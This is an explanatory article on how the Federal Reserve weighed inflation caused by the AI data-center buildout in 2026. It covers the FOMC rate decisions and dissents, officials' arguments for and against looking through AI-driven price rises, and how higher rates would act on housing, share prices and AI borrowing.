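Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may pick up over the next several years as more data centers open and companies learn to use the technology. According to ifeng, Goldman expects AI to lower inflation in the long run, though perhaps by less than the internet boom did in the 1990s. Jefferson said in November that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain. None of these forecasts gives a good reason to expect productivity gains to offset the cost of the buildout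 in 2027.

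## What can the Fed do about inflation that comes from AI investment?

Higher interest rates can reduce spending outside AI, especially on housing, and they may keep people from coming to expect high inflation. They can't increase the supply of memory chips, and they probably do little to slow AI investment. The Fed raised its rate once between June and October 2026, partly because of AI but also because energy was expensive and the economy was strong.

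### The rate decisions of 2026

The Fed's main tool is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The FOMC sets a target range for it, and other borrowing costs tend to follow.

| Meeting | Decision | Target range | Vote | Dissenters, who all wanted a quarter-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | No change | 3.50–3.75% | 12–0 | None |
| July | No change | 3.50–3.75% | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan |
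| September | Up a quarter point | 3.75–4.00% | 12–0 | None |
| October | No change | 3.75–4.00% | 10–2 | Cook, Hammack |

The presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas Feds dissented in July, according to the statement reproduced in Derivative Path's *FOMC Side by Side Comparison July 2026* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *FOMC minutes show uncertainty about inflation* (2026) reports that most participants still thought inflation would ease as the effects of tariffs and earlier energy price increases faded. Investors, however, saw about a one-in-three chance of an immediate rate rise and fully expected one by September, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes.

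The September rate increase was the Fed's first since July 2023. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials projected no cuts through 2027.

The committee paused in October. Warsh said the "monetary medicine" was starting to work, according to Gioino (2026) in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, but the minutes show less confidence. *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) reports that some participants wanted to raise rates at once because they saw few signs of inflation abating, and that a few who supported the pause called it "a close call". Several thought waiting was less risky because investors already expected increases in December and 2027. Such expectations raise mortgage and corporate bond rates, so some of the tightening happens before the Fed acts.

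Most supporters of the pause wanted more data, including on whether demand for AI investment would last and how financing conditions would change, according to Eastmoney's *美联储10月会议纪要：几乎所有官员认为仍需进一步加息* (2026) ("Fed's October minutes: almost all officials think further rate rises are needed"). Almost all participants thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate if the economy developed as they expected. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) interprets this as a forecast of a quarter-point rise in December, but Eastmoney's summary gives no date.

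The Fed's next meeting was due on 8–9 December. On the morning of 8 December, before any decision, ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026) called an increase "nearly certain" and expected the Fed to signal at least one more for 2027. A quarter-point rise would bring the range to 4.00–4.25 percent (Revell, *The Fed is poised to raise rates again*, 2026). Market prices implied a probability of about 91 percent for a December increase, though investors had become less sure of further increases in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease*, 2026).

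### Two reasons for the September increase

All participants supported the September increase, but for different reasons. According to the minutes quoted by Kitco News, "many" wanted a higher path for rates as "insurance" in case strong demand or new supply shocks kept inflation above target. "A number of" others thought a higher path was necessary under the outcome they considered most likely, their "modal" outlook.

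An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an official sees a 70 percent chance that inflation falls to 2.2 percent and a 30 percent chance that it stays at 3.5 percent. The most likely outcome is close to the target, so this official's central forecast gives little reason to raise rates. But the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is

0.7 × 2.2 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.6 percent.

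The official might raise rates to guard against the worse outcome. A colleague who thinks 3.5 percent is the most likely result would raise them because of that forecast, not as a precaution.

Officials who want insurance can stop raising rates once the risk shrinks, while the others will want more increases until their central forecast improves. An official could also expect the memory shortage to end in 2027 and still have voted for the September increase in case it didn't.

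The increase was consistent with what participants had said in June. According to Newsquawk (2026), most described scenarios in which the job market was stable but AI demand, the Middle East conflict or tariffs kept inflation high. Almost all of those participants said some increase in rates would then probably be warranted. They also discussed more favorable scenarios, in which almost all would hold rates steady or eventually cut them.

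Policymakers also had causes other than AI in mind when they raised rates in September. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributed the increase to inflation driven by soaring energy prices. The economy was also strong enough for higher rates. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in July and August, 0.3 percentage points below its average in late 2025, and hiring had picked up in August, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes. AI contributed to that strength through business investment, so the reasons for the increase overlap.

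Wages were not a reason to tighten, because average hourly earnings had risen 3.1 percent in the year to August, a smaller increase than a year earlier. By October, though, a "vast majority" of officials feared that inflation could persist even if gas prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and the AI buildout faded, ABC News reports.

### When do officials expect 2 percent inflation?

This year the Fed's staff have pushed back the date by which they expect inflation to be close to 2 percent, from the end of 2027 in their April forecast to 2028 in June and 2029 in September. Kitco reports that the participants' own September forecast was for inflation to decline toward 2 percent "under appropriate monetary policy". That forecast assumes the Fed does whatever is needed, so it doesn't support the argument that the Fed needs to do nothing.

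In a more precise forecast on 15 July, New York Fed president John Williams said total PCE inflation would fall from about 4 percent to around 3¼ percent by the end of 2026, keep falling in 2027 and reach 2 percent in 2028 (Williams 2026, *Stability of Thy Times*). He repeated the 2028 date on 3 August but warned that the Fed would raise rates if price pressures did not ease (Quartz 2026).

The first step of that forecast now looks unattainable. Inflation was 3.8 percent in October, so it would have to fall by more than half a percentage point in two months. Williams also made the forecast before the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed its methods in a way that lowered the published rate, so the forecast's true error is larger.

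According to *Fed's Williams says AI is now his main inflation concern* (Capurro, 2026), Williams also said that if core PCE prices rose by 0.2 percent a month in the second half of 2026, or about 2.4 percent a year, inflation would be returning to target. A faster pace would suggest that inflation was more persistent.

Prices very likely failed that test in September and October. The 12-month core rate went from 3.0 to 3.3 percent over those two months, so prices rose about 0.3 percentage points more than in the same two months of 2025. They would have passed only if they had risen by no more than about 0.1 percent in total in September and October 2025, but core inflation was running at nearly 3 percent a year then.

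### The case for looking through AI price rises

Central banks sometimes "look through" a price rise, which means leaving interest rates unchanged because they expect it to pass. They often do this when oil prices jump. A rate increase usually takes a year or more to have its full effect, so it may slow the economy after the price shock is over. If Goldman Sachs is right that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2027, much of the effect of a rate increase in December 2026 could come too late.

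Interest rates also don't act on the shortage itself. Wallstreetcn wrote in July that monetary policy has no direct influence over the prices of memory, electricity or software subscriptions.

Higher rates might even delay the end of the shortage by making it more expensive to build new capacity. This argument is more convincing for electricity than for memory. Power plants and transmission lines cost a lot upfront and take decades to earn it back, so interest is a large part of their cost. The two biggest memory makers are South Korean, so US interest rates probably have less influence on their plans.

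Warsh's earlier view that AI would lower inflation leads to a similar conclusion. Rugaber explains that lower inflation could allow the Fed to lower rates. Raising rates would be a mistake if it held back the investment that was going to bring inflation down.

The cost of offsetting AI's effect may be the best argument for looking through it. If AI adds 0.45 points to inflation, offsetting all of that through weaker demand in a single year would, by CIBC's rule of 0.1 points of inflation for each point of the output gap, take

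0.45 ÷ 0.1 = 4.5 percent

of the economy's output. That would be a severe recession, in exchange for removing a price rise that may be temporary. Even if inflation responded three times as strongly, the cost would be 1.5 percent of output.

### Williams's reply

Williams disagreed that the Fed should always ignore such price rises. At a New York Fed event on 9 July, he said that if AI caused a "sustained impulse to demand relative to supply", the Fed shouldn't ignore it.

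If demand exceeds supply for a sustained period, prices can keep rising, and waiting doesn't solve the problem. Interest rates affect this kind of inflation because they influence demand.

Williams did not claim in July that this was already happening. In his reply, he stated when he would act. In his speech on 15 July, he described "a race between available supply and surging demand" and expected the imbalance to shrink as supply grew, though he called its size and duration highly uncertain. He considered interest rates "well positioned" and voted with the majority two weeks later to leave them unchanged. In September, he voted for an increase.

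Inflation has been above the Fed's target for more than five years, which makes it harder for the Fed to wait. Ken Kuttner, a former Fed economist, told Marketplace in *The AI boom created an inflation problem. What's the Fed to do?* (2026) that the decision would be much easier if inflation weren't already well above the desired rate. When a shock raises inflation from 2 percent to 2.5 percent for a while, few people change their plans. But after so long above the target, another shock could persuade workers and companies that high inflation is normal. Some participants raised this concern in September, Kitco reports.

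The September minutes describe longer-term inflation expectations in markets and surveys as stable and consistent with the 2 percent target. That supports patience, but it is weak evidence that the Fed could safely have left rates unchanged, because this stability may depend on investors' belief that the Fed would raise them.

Both sides could be right about different prices. The Fed can reasonably look through a rise in laptop prices caused by a chip shortage. Looking through higher pay for electricians or higher restaurant prices is much riskier, because those reflect demand in the US economy. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI's effect has spread beyond scarce products, and officials have to decide before the data are clear.

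### Beth Hammack's case for acting early

Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, has argued for higher rates more consistently than most of her colleagues. On 2 June she said it was reasonable to hold rates steady for now, but she worried that policy might not be tight enough and saw risks in waiting for proof that high inflation had become embedded (investingLive, 2026).

By the end of June, Cleveland Fed President Hammack was citing AI as a reason for higher rates. In an interview, she called demand for AI infrastructure "endless" and said it could lead to inflation and rate increases, according to Financial News' *Cleveland Fed President Says Massive AI Infrastructure Demand Could Lead to U.S* (2026). The case for looking through the price rises mainly assumes that new supply will catch up soon, which won't happen if demand has no visible limit. Hammack dissented in favor of a rate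 increase in July and again in October.

In November Hammack put more weight on how companies set prices. She said on the 16th that businesses seemed increasingly willing to pass higher costs on to customers, according to EconoTimes' *Hammack Favors Gradual Fed Hikes, Cites Firms’ Growing Willingness to Raise Prices* (2026). This argument doesn't depend on AI. A company that passes on the cost of memory chips will probably also pass on the cost of fuel, so any cost shock then raises consumer prices more.

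Hammack wants to raise rates in small steps. She told students at Ohio State University on 12 November that households and businesses could absorb frequent small moves more easily than larger ones, according to EconoTimes' *Hammack Backs Gradual Fed Rate Hikes as October Inflation Gives Mixed Signal* (2026). Fed governor Christopher Waller prefers a faster start. ABC News reports that he called for a half-point increase in December and said several more might be needed. He also thought companies had come to believe customers would accept price rises of about 3 percent, and he wanted to break "that kind of psychology".

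Other officials reached a similar position based on effects they saw in particular industries. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed had forecast a rate cut for 2026 but later expected an increase. He cited data center construction, tariffs and disrupted fertilizer supplies, and said prices were "skyrocketing" in related parts of the economy, according to Quartz (2026).

### How higher rates could reduce AI's effect

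Higher interest rates could lower inflation from AI investment by making data centers more expensive to finance, holding down share prices, and reducing spending in other industries.

Higher interest rates would probably have little effect on spending on data centers. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 5 percent to buy servers that last five years. The servers lose $2 billion in value each year and the interest is $500 million, so the yearly cost is $2.5 billion. If the interest rate rises by half a percentage point, the company pays another $50 million a year, which raises its yearly cost by 2 percent. A company that expects large profits from AI is unlikely to cancel its order over that.

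Housing is much more sensitive to interest rates. The yearly interest on a $400,000 mortgage goes from $26,000 at 6.5 percent to $28,000 at 7 percent, an increase of almost 8 percent. Houses last far longer than servers, so interest is a larger share of the cost of owning them.

Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, told Marketplace that with so much excitement about AI, he wasn't sure that rates half a percentage point higher would slow investment in it. He thought rising share prices were making many people wealthy and more likely to buy houses and other things, and that higher rates might do more to slow that spending.

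Interest rates affect share prices because investors value future profits less when they can earn more interest elsewhere. If investors require a return of 8 percent, a profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $46.30 today. If they require 8.5 percent, it is worth $44.20, or about 4.5 percent less. AI companies' share prices are especially sensitive to rates because investors expect much of the companies' profit to come years from now.

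So far, higher earnings have outweighed this effect. Share prices rose modestly before the September meeting even though bond yields rose sharply. The manager of the Fed's market operations said that all of the year's gain in share prices came from strong actual and expected company earnings, while the ratio of share prices to earnings had fallen. Higher rates may have helped lower that ratio, but household wealth still grew.

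The third effect is the most dependable. If people build fewer houses, more electricians, steel and construction equipment are available for data centers, and their prices rise less. There are signs that this has started. Mortgage rates have been above 7 percent in recent months, and home sales have "withered", according to ABC News. In July, Williams saw weak home construction, lower federal spending and high energy costs offsetting the AI boom, which held economic growth to about 2 percent. By the third quarter, growth had reached an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which suggests that the weak sectors were no longer enough to offset the strong ones.

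Raising interest rates has two drawbacks. Much of the burden falls on home buyers and builders, who didn't cause the price rises. And although less homebuilding frees carpenters to work on data centers, it doesn't increase the supply of memory chips. Higher rates could still bring total inflation to 2 percent while laptops stay expensive, because the target applies to the average of all prices. If AI adds 0.45 percentage points to inflation, everything else has to add 1.55 points to reach the target.

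### AI borrowing and bond yields

Interest rates would have more influence on the buildout if companies relied heavily on debt. Borrowing is large enough to affect the bond market, but the September minutes don't include a figure for the share of data center spending it funds. In the $10 billion example, a company that paid for four-fifths of its servers from profits would borrow only $2 billion. An extra half a percentage point of interest would then cost it $10 million a year, though it would also give up the interest it could have earned on its own money.

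Government bond yields rose about 0.35 percentage points before the September meeting, and the Federal Reserve's minutes list AI borrowing as one of several explanations. They also cite strong economic data, expectations of higher policy rates, geopolitical events and uncertainty about a Treasury program to buy back government bonds. The minutes don't divide the increase among these causes, so AI's share could be small.

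Borrowing by AI companies can raise yields because they compete with the government and other borrowers for the same savings. The manager linked the wide spread between yields on hyperscalers' bonds and government bonds to the large volume of hyperscalers' bonds and the long maturities of many of them, rather than to fear of default.

Competition for savings helps the Fed slow the economy by making mortgages and other loans more expensive, even when the policy rate stays the same. But when companies want to invest more at every interest rate, the neutral rate (the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy) rises. A given policy rate then holds the economy back less than it used to. That may be one reason several participants in September considered the policy rate "not restrictive or only mildly restrictive".

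The middle of the Fed's target range for its policy rate rose from 3.6 percent in August to 3.9 percent in October, while core inflation rose from 3.0 to 3.3 percent. The policy rate minus core inflation was about 0.6 percent in both months, so by this measure the September increase only kept up with inflation. Measured against long-term inflation expectations, which had been stable, the increase was a real tightening.

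In October, officials warned that rapid growth in AI debt and opaque financing could threaten financial stability, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026). Investors can't easily judge who would bear the losses if data centers earned less than expected. Small rate increases might therefore have little effect on AI investment until lenders lose confidence, and then investment could fall suddenly. The Fed would have reduced AI's effect on prices but caused an unintended downturn.

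### Warsh's November forum

The Fed's Board and its San Francisco branch jointly hosted the 16 November conference where Warsh spoke about AI, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). Duprey (2026) reported the day before, in *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy*, that Warsh was due to spend most of the morning leading panels with the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe.

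Warsh said that wider use of AI had "important implications for monetary policy", according to Inquisitr, but he did not indicate what the Fed would do next. Rugaber notes that Warsh spent more time on AI's risks than in earlier speeches, and that Fed staff have begun to evaluate different scenarios for AI's effects.

The Fed would need different policies for the three scenarios Warsh described. If AI raises productivity and employment stays high, the Fed can tolerate fast growth, though the neutral rate may be higher. If automation puts many people out of work, lower rates could support hiring, but they wouldn't give displaced workers the skills for new jobs. If AI shares collapse and the economy slows, the Fed would probably cut rates. None of the three matches the situation in November, when unemployment was low, growth was fast and inflation was rising.
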